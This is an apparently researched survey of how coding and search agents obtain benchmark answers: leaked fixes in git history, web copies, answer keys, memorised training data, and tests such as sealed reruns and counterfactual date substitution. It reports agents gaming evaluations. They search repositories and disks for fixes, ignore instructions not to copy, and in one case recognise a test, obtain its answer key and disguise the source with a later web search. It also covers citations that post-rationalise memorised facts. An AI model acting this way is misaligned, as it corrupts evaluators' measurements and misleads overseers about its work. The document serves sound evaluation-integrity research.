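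*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives a much lower figure for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, finding that the model used `git show` on the commit with the fix in 4.67% of tasks. Both figures could be right, because Datacurve's label may cover other ways of reading the answer, such as `git log -p`, which also prints the changes, and the agents may have run in different software. But some evidence suggests that the lower figure is an undercount. Opus 4.6's score fell by 6.87 percentage points, from 57.45% to 50.58%, when the later history was removed. Losing the leaked fixes in 4.67% of tasks could lower the score by at most 4.67 points. Chance may account for part of the gap, but the model probably also found some fixes with other commands.

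Reading the fix doesn't always change the result, either. GPT-5.4 opened the fix in 5.33% of tasks, but its score fell by only 3.32 points without the later history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with copying from the web. A leading model solved 351 tasks by copying published fixes word for word from GitHub, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. On about two thirds of these tasks, the model copied a fix that it could apparently have produced some other way.

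People have repaired SWE-Bench Pro in different ways. Dan and colleagues removed the later commits from the images and let the agent connect only to the model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the original history to a hidden folder, giving the agent a new history with a single commit, and restoring the original for grading. It also warns that the official images in one widely used testing framework may still have the flaw. Cursor also gives the agent a new single-commit history. Hiding the original history is less secure than deleting it if the agent can read the folder, because an agent that doesn't find the fix in the repository may search the rest of the disk.

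Gui observed this kind of search. He gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with no network access and no later commits to find. Nearly every model still looked for the answer in at least some runs. The models typically made an honest attempt first. When that stalled, they searched the repository's history, then git's internal storage, and finally temporary folders and installed packages. They rarely searched for the answer on easy problems. These searches couldn't have supplied the fix, so an auditor needs to label attempts and successes separately. CAISI also found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

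### Leaked answers and an answer key on BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests whether agents can search the web for the answers to 1,266 questions, which are hard to find online. An auditor therefore can't treat every page visit as suspect, as they can with visits to the project's GitHub page on a coding benchmark. They have to distinguish pages that contain evidence for an answer from pages that contain both the test question and its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, describe the second kind as a way for agents to copy instead of reasoning. CAISI cites their company's finding that agents had looked up test answers on the dataset site Hugging Face.

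Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with one agent dividing the work among several subagents, and first reported a score of 86.81%. An improved detection system then flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still answered eight correctly, so the score fell to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have been 85.94%.

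Anthropic used the harsher method for its best single-agent result. The improved system found three cases that the original had missed, and Anthropic marked them as wrong without running them again. This lowered the score by 0.24 points, from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent score fell by the same amount, but because the model got three answers wrong once the leaks were gone. The single agent might have answered some of its three correctly by ordinary research.

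The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in two of the runs, after long and fruitless searches, the model suspected that its question belonged to a test, worked out which test it was, and obtained the answer key. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. The Decoder puts the rate of such cases with several agents at 0.87% (11 out of 1,266). The 11 flagged solutions therefore probably include these two runs and nine ordinary leaks.

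These runs are also hard to audit. One of them involved about 30 million tokens (words and fragments of words), far more than a reviewer model can read at once. In one of the two, the model took the answer from the key and then confirmed it with an ordinary web search, so an auditor who read only the end of the transcript would wrongly credit the web search. Anthropic didn't treat the behaviour as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search, but the answer still came from the key, through a tool.

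The agents also left traces on the web. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for each search query, with the words of the query in its address. As agents worked on BrowseComp questions, their queries became pages that search engines could list, and later agents with the same questions found them. At least one agent recognised the pages as remnants of earlier agents' searches. Such a page can contain an earlier agent's guess or show how that agent divided up the question, even if it doesn't contain the answer. An auditor who searches the transcript only for the correct answer would miss this influence. The guess or the way of dividing up the question may also have come from the earlier agent's weights. Blocking known addresses gives limited protection, since each new query can create another page.

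### CAISI's guidance on agent cheating

CAISI has used its own experience to advise people who build and run benchmarks. Its definition of cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, so an agent cheats if it solves the task in a way that makes the score misleading, even if it breaks no stated rule and couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong. This definition is sensible for deciding which results to trust, but a "cheating" label based on it isn't a judgement about the model's honesty.

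CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing transcripts whenever someone adds a benchmark or tests a new model, because new models may find new loopholes. It advises evaluators to use models to read transcripts at scale, starting with reviewers that flag too much and having people narrow the criteria. Benchmark developers can help by providing machine-readable versions of the intended solutions, though perhaps only on request, to keep them out of training data. CAISI also asks evaluators to publish transcripts or, if they can't, to describe their settings and how they reviewed the runs.

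The first advice on prevention is to remove leaked answers. CAISI once found that agents had discovered the answer to a task in Cybench, a set of security puzzles, in a configuration file that its builders had left accessible. Agents also found walkthroughs of Cybench puzzles online, which accounted for three successes by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline. In security tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because they have legitimate reasons to consult documentation. Poolside also had trouble restricting access when it tried to block GitHub, because its test software needed the site to install other programs.

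The instructions should also state the rules accurately. In a test on known software vulnerabilities, CAISI's old prompt told agents to use only the material provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the program's source code. The new prompt permits this but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. Better instructions also led the reviewer models to raise fewer false alarms. If agents rarely break the rules, evaluators can find the runs with violations afterwards and discard them. If violations are common, CAISI suggests making the scoring automatically fail any run that breaks a rule.

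Instructions alone don't stop agents from looking for answers. Poolside told its agent not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the repository's history, and the agent did so less often but didn't stop. The models in *Shortcutting the Fix* responded much better to an instruction to write original solutions, and their ability to solve the tasks hardly suffered. The paper still treats such instructions as an addition to technical barriers, not a replacement for them.

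CAISI wants each benchmark's documentation to specify what agents are allowed to use. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and it learned that other evaluators ran it without access only by reading their published transcripts. Scores from the two settings aren't comparable, because an agent with internet access could look up the fix.

### Recall leaves no tool call

An auditor looks for the step at which the answer arrived, but a transcript has no such step when the model recalls the answer from its weights. It shows the agent reading the faulty file and writing a correct fix, just as it would if the agent had worked the fix out. Gui deliberately counts recall as honest work, since the model already had the knowledge when the run began, and notes that a leading model may remember a project's entire source code. That is reasonable for a study of how agents search for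 leaked answers, but it means that the runs without a label include an unknown number in which the model didn't work out the fix.

*Shortcutting the Fix* includes training memory among the shortcuts it reports, alongside the repository's history and published code. To identify it, an auditor has to rely on indirect signs, such as the model mentioning the version in which the official fix appeared, or writing a long and unusual patch without first opening the file it changes. These signs can be ambiguous, like the fast, identical patches in Song's test on the Django bug. A model can also recall a fix without leaving any sign of it in the transcript.

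Recall likely affects scores on these benchmarks. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In Dan and colleagues' locked version of SWE-Bench Pro, where agents cannot reach the published fixes over the network, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks. The tasks come from public projects whose fixes may have been in the model's training data, and nobody can tell from the transcripts how many it solved from memory.

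## Removing a source and running the agent again

A transcript can show that an agent opened a published fix, but not whether the agent would have passed without it. To test this directly, researchers run the agent on the same tasks with and without a channel that could supply the fix, such as web search or the repository's history, and compare the scores. The most extreme version is a closed-book run, in which the model gets no tools or documents.

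### What the difference in scores measures

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with the web and 65 without it. The gap of 15 points is a net figure:

gap = (share of tasks passed only with the channel open) − (share passed only with it closed)

An agent almost always passes some tasks only after the source is removed, because a search can mislead it and because it may pass a task one day and fail it the next. Without the web, this agent may have failed 15 tasks it had passed before and passed no new ones, or failed 22 and passed 7 new ones. Results for each task would show which happened, but researchers often publish only the totals.

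The gap measures how much the agent's passing depended on the source, not how much what it wrote did. An agent that opens the Django commit may copy its two lines, but without the commit it would probably write something equivalent and still pass. So the gap is usually smaller than the share of runs in which the agent copied something, and it could be zero even for an agent that copies at every opportunity.

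Removing a source doesn't change the model's weights, so the score on the second run counts both tasks the model solved by reasoning and tasks whose answers it remembered.

### What else changes when a channel closes

Two runs of the same agent differ even when nothing else changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models. Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of their difference is about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a gap of less than about four points between two single runs may be due to chance.

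Sealing an environment can also take away tools that the agent has good reason to use. Adams and colleagues point out that agents read the source code of packages their project relies on, and that one task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench requires a video from YouTube. If a sealed agent fails because it can't get something like this, the failure wrongly widens the gap, as if the agent had needed a leaked answer. Agents may also waste effort looking for an answer that is no longer there, as nearly every model did in Gui's sealed environment, and this too makes the gap too large.

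If a source is only partly removed, the difference between the runs with and without it will be too small. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe a SWE-bench Pro task whose history they had sealed. The command that had once displayed the protected commit failed when they replayed it, so the repair looked complete. But the image still held a readable copy of the hidden test, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. They recommend also running agents afresh in the sealed environment and auditing those runs.

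They also give an example of a task that agents could hardly solve without the leak. The agent has to describe an industrial robot's joints from 3D files of its parts. Three AI models had passed by downloading an existing description, each from a different repository. With the network blocked, each model got three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. In that attempt, Claude Fable 5 wrote its own program to read the 3D files and worked out the position of every joint from the shapes. The transcript of this run, unlike its score, provided evidence that the model had derived the answer.

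### Cursor's runs on SWE-bench Pro

Jain's study for Cursor combines an audit with a sealed rerun, which lets us compare how often an agent retrieved a fix with how often it needed one. An auditing model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, probably one for each of the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and transcript but not the result, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix.

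In 57% of all runs, including failed ones, the agent found the merged change or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% of all runs, it took the fix from the repository's history. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix.

The environment sometimes gave the agent a reason to look for an existing fix. One SWE-bench Multilingual task uses a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the test image was built after the bug was fixed, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and began searching for the fix.

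Jain then replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked the network except for an approved list of package registries, the sites from which programmers install software. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. In numbers of tasks:

| | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the channels open | 87.1% of 731 | about 637 |
| Solved with a retrieved fix | 63% of 637 | about 401 |
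| Solved with the channels closed | 73.0% of 731 | about 534 |
| Fewer solved when closed | 637 − 534 | about 103 |

If all the lost passes came from runs that retrieved a fix, the agent needed the fix in about 103 of 401 cases, or roughly a quarter. It could apparently have passed the other 298 tasks without it. This assumes that the audited runs produced the 87.1% score, and that gains and losses on the remaining tasks cancelled out.

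The conclusion that most of the retrieved fixes weren't needed holds even if the second assumption is badly wrong. Suppose the sealed agent solved all 236 tasks it had first solved without retrieval and all 94 it had first failed. Those would be 330 of its 534 passes. The other 204 must be tasks whose fix it had retrieved the first time, which is just over half of the 401 such tasks.

We can't tell from the sealed score whether the agent derived those fixes or recalled them from its weights. It may also have copied some of them despite the seal. Package registries can hold later releases of the project the agent is repairing, and Jain describes the network restriction only as a best-effort control.

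Faults in the benchmark complicate both scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. In some of them, the hidden tests check for details missing from the task description. A copied fix will usually pass such a test, while a sound fix that the agent worked out itself may fail. Some of the 103 lost passes may therefore be correct solutions that failed the tests. A sealed pass on one of these tasks hints at recall, because the model would otherwise have had to guess the missing detail. Other tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass.

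### Older and newer models

Jain ran the same comparison with other models on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table gives each model's result at the highest effort setting listed for it.

| Model | Channels open | Channels closed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
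| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Opus improved by 14.8 points between versions 4.6 and 4.8 with the channels open, but by only 6.0 with them closed. The open scores alone would therefore make the newer model's progress look more than twice as large as it was without access to the fixes. On SWE-bench Pro, the gap between open and closed scores was under 1 point for Opus 4.6, 14.1 for Opus 4.8 and 20.7 for Composer 2.5.

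Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often, though the GPT models did not show the same increase. The figure for Opus 4.6 is less certain than it looks, because the same model lost almost 7 points on SWE-bench Pro in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. The two teams may have used different agent software and prompts. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to work without stopping, so the gap depends on the setup as well as the model.

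The trend also seems to have reversed since. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, which released SWE-bench Pro, audited passing runs and counted the tasks on which an agent had clearly exploited the benchmark, mostly by reading the fix in the history. The rate rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6-Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. But the runs differed in their access to the history and the web. The newest models may have been less likely to look for the fixes, or they may have had fewer ways to reach them. Running all the models with the same access would distinguish the two explanations.

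Cursor sells Composer 2.5, so it has a stake in how the models compare. But Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Jain says Cursor doesn't treat the open score as reliable.

### Blocking leaked answers on the web

Blocking all web access would stop a search agent from doing research as well as from finding leaked answers. Han and colleagues instead blocked one site, Hugging Face, where people had uploaded copies of several benchmarks with the answers. They tested three search agents from Perplexity. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in the fact-finding test SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

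On the affected questions, blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the drop across all of Humanity's Last Exam is about 13 of 2,500 answers, or half a point. Han and colleagues argue that a difference this small still matters when leading models are separated by a point or two.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same GPQA questions again, the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, fell. This suggests that the leaked copies had helped it, even though the agents had scored no better on questions with a leaked copy than on the others. The leaked questions may have been harder, which would have hidden the benefit.

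They also ran the agents without search. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. The rest came from other sites, but the scores don't show how much was ordinary research and how much came from leaks elsewhere. The check for leaks covered only Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name, so it would have missed a copy on someone's blog.

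Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that surveyed agent traces, looked more widely in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* and sorted leaks into three grades. In the mildest, the search results include a web address that suggests benchmark or exam material. In the second, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording but no answer. In the most serious, the page contains both the question and the answer. They ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of mostly medical questions.

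The most serious grade of leak was common on MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, where the agent opened a page with the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. Leaked answers also changed the agent's own answers. On MedQA, another set of exam questions, the agent's current answer was correct in 8% of cases when it found the leak and in 90% afterwards. The 8% is artificially low because the study counted a step with no answer as wrong. The mildest grade had no consistent benefit, as agents that encountered it scored higher on four of the sets and lower on two.

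Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between the agent's overall score there, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 questions without any leak, 20.8%. Treating this difference as inflation assumes that the questions with leaks were as hard as those without. The agent found a full answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score. The remaining difference may come from the milder leaks, or from chance, since the agent got only 16 of the 77 questions right.

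Their small test of Gemini Deep Research shows more clearly how much exposure to an answer can differ from dependence on it. On 100 MedQA questions, the agent visited a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Since it missed only three questions without the web, it answered at least 57 of those 60 correctly without seeing the leaked answer. An audit would have flagged all 60 answers as contaminated, but the rerun suggests that the web changed the result for about two. MedQA dates from 2020, however, so the correct answers without the web may have come from medical knowledge or from exam questions the model saw in training.

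### Removing the search tool or only the answers

*LiveBrowseComp* reports two ways of taking documents away from search agents. In the first, the models answered questions from BrowseComp and three other benchmarks without tools. A question counted as correct if any of four attempts was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%, so the models could produce many of the answers without searching.

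In the second, the models could still search, but only in a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answer. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or looked relevant but didn't help. The first two columns below compare these runs. The last two give average scores with ordinary web search, on BrowseComp and on the researchers' new set of questions about recent facts.

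| Model | No tools, best of four | Supporting documents removed, best of four | BrowseComp with search, average | Recent facts with search, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% |

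Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't find the answer than with no tool. The researchers attribute this to agents mostly searching to confirm their own guesses, and abandoning a correct guess when nothing confirms it. This fits their finding that more than half of the search queries started from the model's own ideas.

The instructions probably contributed too. In the closed-book runs, the models were told to make their best guess when uncertain. The search prompt included instructions to research carefully across credible sources, and an agent that ran out of steps had to answer from what it had gathered. An agent following these instructions might well discard an answer it remembered but couldn't support. Giving both groups the same instruction about guessing would show how much of the drop came from the search itself.

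The choice of baseline matters when measuring dependence on retrieval. MiniMax M2.5 answered 73.0% of BrowseComp questions at least once in four attempts with tools. Search added 28.5 points over the closed-book score of 44.5%. It seems to have added about 65 points over the 8.0% the model scored when the supporting documents were missing, although those runs used a different search system. Using the larger figure would attribute to the documents many answers that the model could have given from its weights.

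### Questions that the weights can't answer

Researchers can switch off a search tool, but they can't easily delete a particular fact from a model's weights. Instead, they can ask about something that happened after the model was trained, which has a similar effect. Older question sets no longer work for this because models can answer many of the questions from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) cites closed-book scores of 62.5% on SimpleQA and 82.9% on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions.

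*LiveBrowseComp* introduces a set of 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. People wrote the questions from records of news events, films, games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes, leaving out anything widely reported. Checkers then discarded any question if they found older pages that could supply all of its recent clues. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

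With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions about recent facts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The rankings also changed. Among the seven open models, GLM 5.1 fell from first on BrowseComp to third on the new questions, while DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to second. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the models being unable to rely on memory, rather than to harder questions, because human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones.

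That comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. New and obscure pages may also be harder to find through the one search service the agents used. If memory were the main cause, the models that knew most without tools should have lost the most points. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score in the table, but it lost 32.4 points, slightly fewer than GLM 5.1.

An agent may still answer part of a recent question from its weights. In one example, a software flaw disclosed in 2026 leads to an older flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is the year of the older flaw, 2020. An agent needs the web for the first step but might recall the rest. The closed-book score shows only that the weights can't supply the whole chain.

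Such questions also become less useful over time, since later models may learn the facts in training. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) addresses this by having agents write new questions from the live web and retiring old ones. On its 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, leading models scored under 11% without tools and under 50% with them.

A test on events after a model's training may still need a search tool that returns only material from before those events, for example when the agent has to predict a result instead of looking it up. Ordinary date filters often let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked date-filtered searches for nearly 400 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. At least one page contained important later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and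 a page directly revealed the answer for 41% and 55%, respectively. These leaks happen because websites update old pages, add links to newer stories and give unreliable dates. They could also affect the runs in which Han and colleagues restricted search to pages from before a benchmark's release, since that filter relied on the pages' own date information.

*BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on recent biomedical studies, uses much stricter controls than a search engine's filter. It turns off general web search and gives agents scientific literature tools that recheck every returned date. The tools also remove links to papers that cite a study, and block the study the task is based on. Agents made 17,429 tool calls, and none of the 8,071 records they received had a date after the cutoff. However, a date check would miss a record that someone had revised without changing its date.

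Coding agents can also be tested on private problems instead of recent ones, since these have no published fix for the agent to find or the model to have memorised. Cursor draws the tasks for its own benchmark, CursorBench, from real sessions with its product. It reports that Opus 4.8 at maximum effort scores 63.8% at $7.59 per task, and Composer 2.5 scores 63.2% at $0.55. On the sealed SWE-bench Pro, Opus was 19 points ahead of Composer. Composer may really be better at the kind of work Cursor's customers do, or its training may have suited it to tasks from Cursor's own product. Outsiders can't easily check which, because independent testers don't have access to the private tasks.

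## Editing the retrieved text to see whether the answer follows

Many systems that answer from retrieved documents also cite them, but the model may not have got the fact from the document it cites. A model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from its weights, then find a retrieved document that agrees and cite that. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, but faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to write it.

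Cohere built the model Command R+ for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering with documents fetched at the time of the question. Researchers tested whether it would cite a document that gave no evidence for a claim. The model first answered real search queries with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to the end of another document, and asked again. The phrase alone was not evidence for anything, but when the model repeated it in the new answer, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was a random one, 57% if the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited the document for something else.

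So the model's citations depend partly on matching words. The document the model had first cited was still in the context and may well have supplied the fact, so this doesn't establish that the answers came from the weights. Wallat and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to change the relevant information in the cited document and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing a fact and asking again

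This test is called counterfactual substitution. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, apply it mostly to dates. For the question "When was the first Apple iPhone made?", it works like this:

1. The model answers with the retrieved passages in its context and gives the year as 2007.
2. A program finds a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, here 2007.
3. It replaces that value throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one, here 1967.
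4. The model answers the same question again with the edited passages.
5. If the new answer says 1967, the program labels it as coming from the context. If it says 2007, the program labels it as coming from the weights, because 2007 no longer appears anywhere in the context. If it gives neither year, the program discards the case.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. When the researchers changed a date in passages about the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

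Editing the year in the retrieved passages helps when the passages and the weights both contain it, because the two then give different years. Removing a source fails in that case.

The method goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany, and their model went on answering "Germany". They considered only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

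*M* = *p*(original) / (*p*(original) + *p*(substitute))

Here *p*(original) is the share of new answers that repeat the old value, and *p*(substitute) is the share that give the planted one. If 30 of 100 answers repeat the old value, 50 give the planted one and 20 give something else, the ratio is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. The ratio leaves out answers that give neither value, which were common in some of the experiments.

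Longpre and colleagues found that the ratio rose with model size. On questions similar to the training data, it went from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Models trained on poorly retrieved passages relied more on memory, presumably because those passages had often been no help. People who read some of the edited passages picked out the planted answer in 82% of them, compared with 91% for the right answer in unedited ones. Some edits therefore produce a passage that doesn't clearly say what the researcher intended.

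### How often cited answers came from memory

Abbas and colleagues ran the date test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B. They used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, with five retrieved passages per question. The last column below gives the share of all tested answers in which the model stated both dates and wrote that the source seemed wrong.

| Model | Answers with a clear label | From memory | Rate | Gave both dates and objected |
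|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% | 0.9% |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, which makes sense if they store more facts. The largest clearly did so more often than the two smallest, but the rates for the 3B, 7B and 14B models are too close to rank with confidence. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

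The four largest models added citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims taken from the passages. None of these citations could support the date, because the edit had removed it from every passage.

These models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the ones behind current agents, so the rates aren't reliable estimates for today's systems. The discarded cases could also matter, because in 19% to 24% of the tests the answer contained neither the true date nor the planted one, and nobody knows where those answers came from.

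The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes repeated the planted date but questioned it. When the edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, for example, it gave 2029 with citations, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, it objected like this and also gave the date from its weights. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context because they assert the planted date. Leaving them out would have raised the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. About four fifths of the objections concerned ordinary years that were wrong only in light of what the model knew, rather than implausible future dates.

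### Two choices that moved the results

How far the researchers moved the date made a large difference. The table above uses their default of 18 to 40 years.

| Distance of the planted date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model should reject an edited text that dates the first iPhone to the nineteenth century, so the rejection is weak evidence of where the model got the year in the original run. Abbas and colleagues accept that their rates partly measure resistance to implausible evidence. They regard the rate under the smallest change as the best approximation to provenance, which makes 4.6% and 8.5% the more useful figures for these two models. The 7B model also answered from memory more often when the prompt included four worked examples of cited answers (12.6% of the time)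 than when it included none (5.4%).

The researchers' program at first mistakenly edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore have 2029 in its body and 2016 in its title. If the model answered 2016, the program labelled the answer as recall, although the model could have copied the year from the title. The researchers found the mistake when people checked 97 cases without seeing the program's labels and disagreed with the program on 18, 15 of them because of the unedited titles.

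The true value was still visible in a title or in the question itself in 31% to 95% of the cases first labelled as memory, depending on the model and question set. After the researchers began editing titles and dropped any question that contained the value, the rate of cases labelled as memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, whose questions each have many answers, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%.

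In a second check, three people labelled 120 answers from the 14B model, and the majority label matched the corrected program's 82.8% of the time. In nearly all the mismatches, the program labelled the answer as coming from the passages, while the people labelled it as coming from memory. Most of the mismatched answers gave the planted date but objected to it, so the main difference was in how to classify an answer that drew on both sources.

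### Why checking for support fails

The usual way to check a citation is to ask whether the cited passage supports the claim. Programs do this with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues tried to use this method to distinguish claims made from memory from claims taken from passages, but their results were no better than chance, even when they checked only the cited passage.

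In ordinary use, a model answering from memory may pick a citation that agrees with what it has already written. If the retrieved passages give a date as 2007 and the model also learned that date in training, the citation supports the claim either way. Even a perfect check of whether citations support claims couldn't show which source the model used.

That argument doesn't explain the experiment, though, because after the edit no passage agreed with the claims made from memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 memory cases and in 96.5% of the others, so comparing the dates would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. But the entailment model gave the memory claims a higher average support score, 0.329 against 0.214. It seems to have missed the contradictory number, perhaps because the passage and the claim were about the same subject.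 Three other entailment models did no better. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of entailment models, while the case against support checking in ordinary use rests on the earlier argument.

### Signals from the model's probabilities

Counterfactual substitution needs a value that a program can find and change, which only about 70% of the ASQA answers had. It also requires the model to write a second answer. Several methods that take less compute use the probabilities that a model assigns to words it has already written.

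One group of methods deletes parts of the context. Let *R* be the answer, *Q* the question and *C* the set of retrieved passages. The leave-one-out score of a passage *d* is the fall in the answer's log-probability when someone deletes that passage:

score(*d*) = log *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without *d*, *Q*)

A large score means the answer becomes much less likely without the passage. If two passages both give the answer, each can score close to zero, because the other is still there when one is removed.

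Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many random combinations of sources instead, usually single sentences. For each combination, they calculate the probability *f* of the original answer, then fit a simple equation to the results:

log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is 1 if the sentence was present and 0 if it wasn't, and its weight *w* becomes the sentence's score. The fitting method assumes that only a few sentences matter, so it pushes most of the scores to zero. This saves a lot of computation. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences.

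Another group of methods compares the model's probabilities with and without all the retrieved text. The simplest version looks at the disputed value *v*, such as a year, at the point where it appears in the answer:

change = log *p*(*v* | *C*, *Q*, answer so far) − log *p*(*v* | *Q*, answer so far)

Suppose a model gives "2007" a probability of 0.90 without the passages and 0.97 with them. The natural log of the probability rises by only about 0.07, so the passages made little difference. For an obscure date that goes from 0.02 to 0.97, it rises by about 3.9.

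The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities of all the possible next words, not just the one the model wrote. If *P* is the distribution with the passages, *N* the distribution without them, and *M* the average of the two, then:

JSD(*P*, *N*) = ½ Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *M*(*x*)) + ½ Σ *N*(*x*) log(*N*(*x*) / *M*(*x*))

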